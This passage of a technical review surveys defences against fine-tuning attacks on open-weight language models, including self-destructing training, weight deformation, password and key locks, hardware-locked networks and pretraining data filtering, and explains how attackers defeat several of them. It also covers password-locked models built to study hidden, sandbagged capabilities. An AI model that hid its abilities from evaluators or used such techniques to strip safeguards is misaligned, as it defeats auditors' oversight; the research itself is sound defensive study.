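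Their training method simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. TAR adapts this method to large language models. They tested the original method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but be bad at learning to identify their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random model learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

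The simulated adversary could try 50 fine-tuning configurations in each of six searches. The blocked model learned the gender task about as poorly as a model with random weights, whatever the amount of data. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to produce this effect, although the adversary fine-tuned for up to 1,000 steps. An older method that did not simulate fine-tuning had no visible effect.

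The experiment covered one task on a tiny model, and the developer had to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence and expected attackers to learn to overcome some of these techniques. Despite the method's name, the model stays intact and just fails to learn the blocked task, which is why Zloczower and colleagues classify the method with TAR rather than with later methods that make a model collapse.

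### How SEAM ties harmful learning to general ability

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that trains a model so that a fine-tuning step towards harmful answers also makes it less competent in general. It works on gradients. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.

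Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is a small number. The loss on ordinary examples then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\, \lVert g_a \rVert \lVert g_b \rVert \cos(g_a, g_b).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their cosine is positive and the attacker's step also improves the model's ordinary answers. If they point in opposing directions, the cosine is negative and the step makes those answers worse. For example, in a model with two weights, where $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine is −0.6, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.06.

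SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as negative as possible, while minimising two other terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos(g_a, g_b).$$

The unlearning term $L_{\text{ul}}$ is the negative of the model's loss on harmful answers, so minimising it makes those answers less likely. An attacker then needs more steps to bring them back, and each step does more damage. $L_{\text{up}}$ is the loss on polite refusals, which keeps the model stable and useful. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

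Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights, about $5 \times 10^{19}$ of them in a model with 7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect by comparing gradients at two nearby points, and they prove that the error shrinks as the points get closer. This is the paper's only theorem, so the paper proves nothing about how the model holds up under attack. The formula for the attacker's step holds only near the released weights. Both gradients change as the attacker trains, and the developer can no longer keep them opposed, so only tests can show whether the damage continues.

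### What the SEAM tests found

Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On Llama 2, their main test model, SEAM lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks, reaching 94.4% accuracy on judging the sentiment of film reviews (94.0% without SEAM) and 17.3% on school mathematics problems (18.8% without).

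They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples at five strengths, repeating each attack 20 times. The table shows averages in percent. A classifier scored how harmful the answers were. General ability is the average score on the same four benchmarks, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Attack | Harmfulness, no defence | Ability, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
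| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Under the three weaker attacks, the defended model remained harmless and lost up to 11.5 points of ability. Under the two strongest, it collapsed, and its sample answers were only strings of disconnected words. Rerunning the same attack was enough to defeat RepNoise, but it would probably not help here, because the defended model's standard deviation across repeats was at most 1.4 points. When Wang and colleagues left out $L_{\text{sd}}$, attacks hardly affected the model's ability, which confirms that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

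The abstract describes the result as a "no-win situation for adversaries". Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. None of the attacks in the main tests on Llama 2 met both conditions, but three results elsewhere in the paper do:

| Defended model | Harmfulness | Ability | Same attack without SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 17.5 | 40.4 | 77.4 and 50.0 |
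| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12.6 | 35.5 | 78.0 and 61.3 |
| Llama 2, attacked with kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on | 11.7 | 49.7 | 27.1 and 51.9 |

These breaches are small, and the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. SEAM still reduced harmfulness a great deal in all three cases. But the breaches show that an attack can produce a model that is slightly harmful and still works, which falls between the two outcomes the abstract describes.

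The model can also resist harmful training without collapsing. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest ordinary, harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, while ability stayed at 50.8%. The model did collapse in the longest runs, of 50,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SEAM on very large models, and that future attacks might target one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. Zloczower and colleagues classified SEAM but did not test it, so the evidence that it resists longer training comes from its inventors.

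### Two collapse methods that outside groups tested

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train a model to break down into repeating one fixed word, such as "error". Their collapse loss, $\ell_{\text{collapse}}$, is low when the model predicts that word regardless of what came before. During training, they minimise

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\, D_{\text{general}}\big).$$

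The first term trains the released model to behave well. The second simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and rewards the model if it then answers ordinary dialogue with "error". A real attack takes many such steps, and each is meant to push the model further into collapse.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune a closed model on data uploaded by customers, who never hold the weights. Yi and colleagues used at most 500 examples in the purely harmful attacks.

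In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has the weights and can retrain them with any data and any objective. They train the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text. If a user asks about killing someone, for example, the model gives instructions for making coffee. Harmful fine-tuning has to make these answers less likely. Chen and colleagues expect this to also weaken the model's general ability to write good answers, because the irrelevant answers are high-quality.

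The SDD paper supports this with a theorem about a simplified model, which selects features of its input and combines them linearly. The theorem shows that there are parameter settings under which harmful fine-tuning lowers the simplified model's accuracy on general tasks, but not that training a real language model with SDD produces such settings.

In outside tests, neither method reliably caused a collapse. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defences, including these two, with 9,000 harmful examples. The Zephyr model defended with CTRAP became harmful but kept most of its general ability. Under the most aggressive training setting, Llama 3.1 became almost as harmful with either method as with no defence.

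SDD also made almost no difference on two models in TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that left the model's general ability mostly intact, so SDD may still cause a collapse under some training configurations, but an attacker who tries enough of them can avoid one.

### Slowing training by deforming the weights

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study something close to Henderson and colleagues' unused measure, the computing time an attacker saves. They look for a change to the released weights that makes fine-tuning take as many steps as possible without changing the model's answers.

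Their approach relies on curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in each. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. If the curvature in the first weight is 10,000, any step size above 0.0002 makes that weight overshoot further each time, so training diverges. At a step size just below 0.0002, the error in the second weight shrinks by only about 0.02% per step, and reducing it to 1% of its original size takes about 23,000 steps. With even smaller steps, the updates can stop having any effect because computers store numbers with limited precision.

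For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is certain to come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $L$ is the largest curvature and $\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert$ is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. Multiplying $L$ by 10,000 multiplies this number by about 100. The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger $L$ takes away the attacker's guarantee of fast training without proving that every attack on a given model must be slow.

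The largest curvature of a model with billions of weights is hard to control directly. Rosati and colleagues proved that it can't fall below a value that depends on individual weight matrices, the tables of numbers that make up each layer. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values, together called its spectrum, are the stretching factors. If $H$ is the table of all second derivatives of the loss and $\sigma_1$ the largest singular value, then

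$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \kappa\,\sigma_1(B).$$

$B$ is one of the model's weight matrices. The factor $\kappa$ depends on how strongly the rest of the network stretches its inputs and on how well the directions it stretches line up with the directions $B$ stretches. Increasing the largest singular value of $B$ therefore increases the curvature, unless these directions line up badly.

Their method, SpecDef, multiplies a few singular values in selected layers by a large number and compensates elsewhere so that the model's output stays the same. A model with two weights shows why this makes training difficult. Suppose it multiplies its input $x$ by 2 and then by 3, returning $6x$. With the weights 2,000 and 0.003, it still returns $6x$. Adding 0.001 to the second weight changes the output to $6.002x$ in the original model, but to $8x$ in the modified one.

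Deforming ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. In tests on Llama 3.1, general benchmark scores changed by about one point at most, even with a multiplier of one billion.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.1 from which an earlier method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions back to 60% within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the training setting. With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, the model broke down within about ten steps at all five settings, in all three repeats. SpecDef also withstood three training methods that take curvature into account, once the multiplier was high enough. Ten earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise, failed when the researchers varied the training settings.

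In practice, SpecDef also works by destroying the model, because an attacker who takes training steps of the usual size makes it diverge. A multiplier that is too small can speed up training instead. The most serious drawback for an open-weight model is that SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless uses that SEAM allows, such as adapting the model to a company's documents.

### What an informed attacker can undo

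Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where somebody is. SpecDef can make accidental removal of a model's safeguards less likely. For security, they proved a limit on their own method. An attacker who knows how it works can reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ by training a model about $k$ times larger. If $M$ is a million, tripling the model's size reduces the singular value to 100. The defender can freely square $M$, but the attacker then only has to double $k$ to reach the same reduced value.

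In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the deformation required a model about four to ten times larger, depending on the multiplier. Even the largest of these needed only 9.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. With a model of hundreds of billions of weights, the same increase in size would be expensive, but not for a government or a large company.

Rosati and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about neural networks, that changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without bound while preserving the model's behaviour. Any defence that slows training this way, including SpecDef, is therefore open to the same attack. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training can't provide security guarantees, and suggest exploring methods that don't depend on it, such as cryptography and secure hardware.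 They published their defence and the general attack on it together, whereas SFLL's inventors proved their lock secure against particular attacks and other researchers found the attack that broke it.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the collapse SEAM causes, because SEAM lets harmful training proceed but makes it damage the model. SEAM's unlearning term, however, is meant to make the attack take longer.

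### The attacker keeps the original file

If a fine-tuning attack destroys the model, an attacker who kept the downloaded file can start again from a fresh copy, having lost only the computing time spent on the failed attempt.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could repair a collapsed SEAM model by training it on 10,000 further examples, using 50 times the compute of the original attack. The model's ability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. They conclude that a full repair might take as much compute as training a model from scratch, but this matters only if the attacker no longer has a copy of the model from before the collapse.

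For an attacker, a collapsed copy is no worse than one that still refuses, and a failed attempt takes far less computing power than training a model. In the main SEAM test, the attacker trained the model on 1,000 examples in a single pass. If each had about 200 tokens (words or parts of words), that was 200,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, so an attacker could fail some ten million times before using as much computing power on training as Meta did. To meet Henderson and colleagues' goal of making an attacker prefer to start from scratch, a collapse method would have to defeat almost every attack that someone might try in that many attempts.

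Self-destruction is more useful where the attacker can't keep a copy. Some security chips erase their keys when they detect that someone is opening them, which works because the attacker has no other copy. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers keeps the weights, charges for each attempt and can close the account of a customer whose models keep collapsing. Collapse can also help when someone accidentally fine-tunes an open-weight model on harmful data, because they will notice if the model produces gibberish but might deploy it without noticing that it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

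*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) and Wang and colleagues both report that safeguards against retraining, including a self-destructive one, have also failed against changes that involve no retraining.

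## Capabilities hidden behind a password or key

A locked capability is the closest counterpart to a locked chip because it has a key, unlike TAR, SEAM and similar safeguards. The ability is in the released weights, but it appears only when someone supplies a secret. The secret can be a password in the prompt, a rearrangement of the weights, or a key inside the hardware that runs the model.

### Password-locked models

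In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' abilities behind passwords to see how easily the abilities could be unlocked. They worried that an auditor who only prompts a model during safety testing may miss a dangerous ability. To study how often that happens, they needed models with an ability they knew was present but hidden.

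They trained each model on two kinds of example. If $x$ is a problem, $p$ the password and $y$ the answer to imitate, the training set is

$$\{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(p + x + p,\; y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\},$$

where $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ is a capable model and $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ a much poorer one. In the coding task, for example, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as well as it could when it saw the password, and otherwise to imitate the clumsy attempts of a model with 1 billion. The other main tasks were competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and multiple-choice questions.

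The locks were weak against fine-tuning. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration (a problem with a correct solution) often restored most of the hidden performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. The model quickly got better at explaining faulty programs, but never did as well as it did with the password.

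Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects, even those with a different password, although this varied between subjects on the multiple-choice questions. When people could recognise good answers but not supply them, rewarding the model for correct answers often restored performance too. This failed when the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was almost nothing to reward, as in mathematics.

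To test whether these locks were easy to remove only because they were superficial additions to a finished model, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on a toy task with the lock already in place. Unlocking those models took two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still a small number. The researchers did not try to protect their locks, for instance by adding a self-destructing method, so their results do not show the limit of what a determined developer could achieve.

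Later work mostly confirms the finding. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) restored nearly all of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but could not get coherent answers from a model whose developers had reinforced its lock with representation rerouting. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) report in *Locket* that this reinforcement also makes the model worse at tasks that nobody meant to lock.

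### Passwords for approved users

Other researchers want to use the same mechanism as a real safeguard. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the case of a licensed doctor who asks about prescription drugs and gets the same refusal as everyone else. It gives approved users a key of ten random tokens to put in front of their requests. Training teaches the model to prefer answering restricted questions in full when the key is present and refusing them when it is absent.

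Three Llama models with this lock correctly answered or refused medical questions at least 99.7% of the time, and questions about invented authors between 95% and 98% of the time. Their general ability hardly changed. But the medical test shows only that the mechanism works, because the locked knowledge was never secret. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which anyone can download, scored 75.4 on the medical questions, compared with 84.1 for the locked version with its key.

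Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. This doesn't support their conclusion that only an exact match opens the lock, because it doesn't show how the models respond to near misses. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token keys, and a random guess will almost never resemble the right one. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested a differently trained password lock and found that altered spellings of the password, and even some wrong passwords, reopened it. A chip's comparator checks every bit of the key, whereas a language model has only learned to respond to text that looks enough like its password.

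The SudoLM tests left out the attacker who matters for an open-weight release, one who fine-tunes the weights. Like Greenblatt's locks, SudoLM's lock comes from fine-tuning on examples with and without a key, so there is little reason to expect it to resist further fine-tuning any better.

He and colleagues concluded that a safe lock should have no shared secret. They designed Locket for companies that sell features of a closed model separately, such as mathematics or coding. The company already knows who its customers are, so it checks the customer's account and attaches small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse whatever the customer hasn't paid for. In their tests, the model refused all locked requests and lost at most 7% of its performance on the others. Adversarial prompts succeeded at most 5% of the time, including ones written with the help of an identical copy of the model.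 They left out fine-tuning because customers never receive the weights, and they accept that someone who had the weights could use it to reactivate the locked features. Locket may suit a company that runs its own model, but it doesn't apply to weights that anyone can download.

### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the tiered language model, the most direct attempt at a lock for open weights. Its key is a list of swaps. For example, if a toy model computes $ax + b$ and is released with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the public gets $2x + 5$, while someone with a key that swaps the two numbers gets $5x + 2$ from the same file. In the real models, the key swaps attention heads and neurons between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights.

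Rearranging an ordinary model this way would ruin it, so the developer has to train it for both arrangements from the start. During the original training, the developer updates the swappable weights based only on the rearranged model's errors, and the other weights based on both versions' errors. The public version therefore learns to depend on the weights that stay in place. The developer then trains the swappable weights on the private material, using the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public version's predictions. This can add as little as 5% to the computation needed for the original training.

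The separation between the keyed and public versions was clear in models with 180 million and 650 million weights. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish, or learned to follow instructions and won more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test. The public version did not improve at Spanish and won about 15% of the comparisons. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

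El Feghali and colleagues tested attackers who have the weights. In the most informative experiment, the attacker knew half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public version on them to try to bring out the rest. The researchers ran the same attack on two models that had never seen any biographies. All three models learned the known half at similar speeds, and none answered any question about the other half correctly after 100 passes over the data. Beerel and colleagues' definition of a secure chip lock requires this comparison between attackers with and without the locked object. In this one attack, having the locked model gave the attacker no advantage.

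They contrast this with password-locked models, which a few examples could unlock. The comparison is uneven because Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills, and solving one problem is much like solving the next. An invented person's salary is unrelated to anyone else's, so fine-tuning on half the biographies could not reveal the other half unless the lock leaked. The test shows that the lock hides stored facts from this attack, but not whether an attacker would learn a skill such as Spanish faster from a model with that skill hidden inside it. Dangerous expertise probably consists of both facts and skills.

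The other two attacks also failed. An attacker with part of the key got almost nothing until they had more than 90% of it, unlike with the XOR locks that Plaza and Markov attacked, where a nearly right key gave nearly right answers. Looking for unusually large or small weights partly revealed which weights the key moves, but not where it moves them. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only three attacks, on small models, that stronger attacks might exploit what the weights reveal, and that they have no proof of security.

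The key for the 650-million-weight model takes up 12.7 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. That is far too little to hold a language, so nearly all of what the model needs to produce Spanish must be in the public file. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible key and keep the one that makes the model produce Spanish. As with chip locks that have short keys, the protection can only come from the difficulty of that search, so a proof of security would have to assume that the search is hard. Here, nobody has tied that difficulty to any established cryptographic assumption.

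### Networks that need keyed hardware

Chip designers have also applied logic locking to neural networks directly. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, presented a scheme called HPNN for companies that want to publish a network's weights but let only paying customers use it. (Srivastava had co-invented Anti-SAT four years earlier.) The customer's device holds a key in protected memory, and each key bit $K$ controls one neuron. If the neuron would normally compute $Ax + b$ from its input $x$, it computes

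$$z = (-1)^{K}(Ax + b)$$

instead, and passes on $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is EPIC's XOR gate in arithmetic form. A neuron that should pass on 2 gets −2 with the wrong key bit and passes on 0. The company trains the network with the key in place, so the weights fit that key and no other.

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73% to 80% and that the lock withstood fine-tuning. *Deep-Lock*, also from 2020, describes another scheme, which scrambles the weights with components borrowed from ciphers, and makes similar claims.

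Neither of those claims deals with an attacker who queries a working device. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), gave the attacker the published weights and such a device, the standard assumption in research on chip locks. The ordinary SAT attack doesn't carry over, because neurons compute with real numbers and not with bits, so they developed a different one. It recovered every key bit in all twelve locked networks they tested. These are the results for the longest key on each type of network:

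| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with random wrong keys | Queries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

On the small network, the attacker needed exactly three more queries for each additional key bit, so a longer key would have helped very little. The larger networks took more work to attack, but a random wrong key lowered ResNet's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, probably because 196 neurons are a small share of a network that size. Someone could therefore have used the network without paying by entering any key. SARLock had the same weakness, but its designers accepted it in exchange for forcing attackers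 to make a huge number of queries. HPNN on a large network neither required that many queries nor stopped people from using the network with a wrong key.

Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of locking is insecure for neural networks, as is every variant they could foresee. They suggest instead building key bits into the chip's arithmetic units, where each bit would affect many more calculations.

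Other schemes tie weights to hardware without giving each neuron a key bit. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes "soft" locks, which only make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong machine, and "hard" locks based on a device's physical fingerprint. The Austrian research centre SCCH (2024) built a prototype that encrypts some of a network's weights for one industrial machine, so that the network performs poorly on a cloned machine. SCCH rates attacks on the encryption as unlikely to succeed but considers fine-tuning a major threat.

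Because a secure processor is too small and slow to run a whole language model, the usual approach is to divide the work between it and an ordinary graphics chip. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes recent designs as working on a "lock-and-key" principle. The graphics chip receives weights that a secret transformation has made useless, does most of the arithmetic with them, and returns results that only the secure processor can correct. As with chip locks, a cycle of attacks and new defences has begun. An attack called ArrowMatch led to a defence called ArrowCloak, which *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) called both the defences and the attacks largely ad hoc, and set out to define the underlying operations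 formally.

All of these hardware schemes protect a company's property from people who own the device. They could restrict a dangerous ability only if everyone with the hardware were trustworthy, or if the device also checked what its owner was doing.

### When one key leaks

Everyone who downloads a locked model gets the same file, so one key opens every copy. SudoLM's key is a line of text that an approved doctor could paste into an email. For a tiered model with 100 billion weights, El Feghali and colleagues put the key at 266 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs. They present the small size as an advantage because the developer can easily send keys to many users, but it also makes it easy for those users to share them.

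EPIC's activation messages limit what someone can do with a leaked chip key. A downloaded model has no comparable mechanism, and neither do HPNN's published weights once someone has recovered the key from a single device.

The developer also can't change the lock after release. Liu and colleagues name the fixed key as a limitation of SudoLM and call for strict control over who has it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a lock that keeps working when the owner updates the network, which earlier schemes struggled with, but it leaves language models to future work. Even with such a lock, the old key would still unlock every copy of the old weights.

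More approved users also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of losing the key or giving it away. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 1% with ten users and 63% with a thousand. However strong the cryptography, a key is therefore much harder to keep secret among thousands of doctors or biologists than within a single laboratory.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by withholding weights instead of a key. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a model so that a sensitive ability, such as virology, collects in a separate module. Removing the module leaves a model close to one that never saw the material, and fine-tuning recovers less of the ability than it does after methods that make a finished model forget. The module could also leak, but an attacker can't recover it from the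 public file by searching for a key, because the file doesn't contain it.

### Demonstrations as an oracle

An attacker can also ignore the key and restore the ability from examples. A demonstration serves the same purpose as the oracle (a working chip) in an attack on a locked chip, because both give the attacker inputs paired with correct answers. Both work because the locked object already contains most of what the attacker wants. A locked netlist leaves open only the functions that some key would produce, and a password-locked model has in effect two ways of behaving, so a little evidence can be enough to find the right one. One solved problem couldn't teach a model to program if it lacked the ability, and one output couldn't reveal the function of an unknown chip.

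The analogy first fails on where the attacker gets correct answers. A chip's oracle has to be a copy of that chip with the right key in it, and a designer can sometimes keep every copy out of the attacker's hands. Demonstrations for training a model, by contrast, can come from a textbook, a human expert or another model. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately took theirs from sources other than the password-locked model, including GPT-4 for coding and mathematics. Even a developer who keeps the key perfectly secret therefore can't control who supplies correct answers.

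Fine-tuning also gives the attacker less certainty than the SAT attack, which ends with a proof that the key is right. Fine-tuning changes the weights without ruling out any possibilities, and the resulting ability may be partly newly learned and partly recovered. Nobody can tell from the outside whether more remains hidden. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It matters much less to someone who only wants a useful model, like the seller of surplus chips for whom AppSAT's approximate key is good enough.

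One wrong oracle output could make the SAT attack discard the right key, but fine-tuning can recover some of a locked model's capability even from flawed demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a weaker model's often incorrect answers, the locked models performed better than the answers they were trained on, though often far below what the password would have unlocked. Training on more of the same examples did not close the gap.

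This kind of lock is therefore weakest for knowledge that many people already have and can demonstrate, and strongest where outsiders have no good answers to use for fine-tuning. The strongest cases include private facts, such as the invented biographies, and skills beyond those of any available expert. For such skills, Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be an unreliable way to find out what a model can do.

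## Capabilities left out of training

TAR, SEAM and password locks all start with a model that has a dangerous ability and try to stop people from using that ability. A developer can instead try to avoid creating it. The simplest way is data filtering, or removing documents about a dangerous subject before training begins. There is then no ability to unlock, although someone may still be able to teach it to the model.

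### Hidden and absent abilities

A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge or may have it and not show it, and its answers aren't enough to tell which. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with small language models. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on texts in both languages, until the two gave almost identical predictions. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

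When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the other two, which were about equally slow to learn it. Its weights had kept something that its outputs no longer showed. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

A practical way to test whether a model lacks an ability is to teach it that ability and compare the training time with that of a model that never had it. The closer the two times are, the more completely the ability is absent. El Feghali and colleagues made the same comparison with their invented biographies.

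### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering out the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover. They used a language model to list 6,178 technical terms from papers on these subjects. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, their weak filter ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept the harmless ones, so it removed only 5.0%.

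On one test set, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on the target subjects. Filtering added little to the computation needed for training, less than 1% even in a version that used the classifier in both phases.

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models made up for the missing documents by seeing some of the others twice. The table gives percentages of correct answers before any attack, where guessing would score 25% on the biology questions:

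| | Biology questions, options shown | Biology questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The version with hidden options measures knowledge better, because models can often guess from the wording of the options. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess this way, but they suspect some such clues remained. Filtering did not clearly reduce general ability. The weak filter's apparent gain probably means little, because it comes mostly from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage.

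They also tried to teach a filtered model false biology, using documents that another language model had rewritten. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions.

### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking (the representation rerouting in the TamperTest ranking), used alone and with latent adversarial training. They report that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning best, by more than an order of magnitude. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' biology at all. This is what one would expect if the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because the Wikipedia text didn't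 contain it.

The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it was not very large. They expect good data to be a greater obstacle than computing power, because the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

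Later experiments that used medicine as a harmless substitute were less favourable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained models on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted the fine-tuning tokens needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting unseen papers. A filtered model with about 1 billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel and about 3,000 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used.

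The two results measure different things. Predicting medical text is easier than answering expert questions, and the unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so part of the catching up was probably learning how papers are written. But the gap between the results is so large that "withstands 300 million tokens" means little without a description of the capability the attacker was trying to regain.

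Filtering works better when it removes less than a whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 30 times less. To catch up with an unfiltered model, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, the forgetting method that TAR's inventors had used for comparison. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

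Glarou and Jaggi went further than filtering by adjusting the weights, once every 50 training steps, to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. The model then needed 2.1 million tokens of training to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and it lost little general ability. That is still only 0.01% of the original training. The method also gives up part of filtering's advantage, because the removed documents have now influenced the weights, and nobody has examined how much of their content remains there.

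### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, while models with circuit breaking mostly failed even then. Combining the two methods worked as a defense both with and without the summary, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

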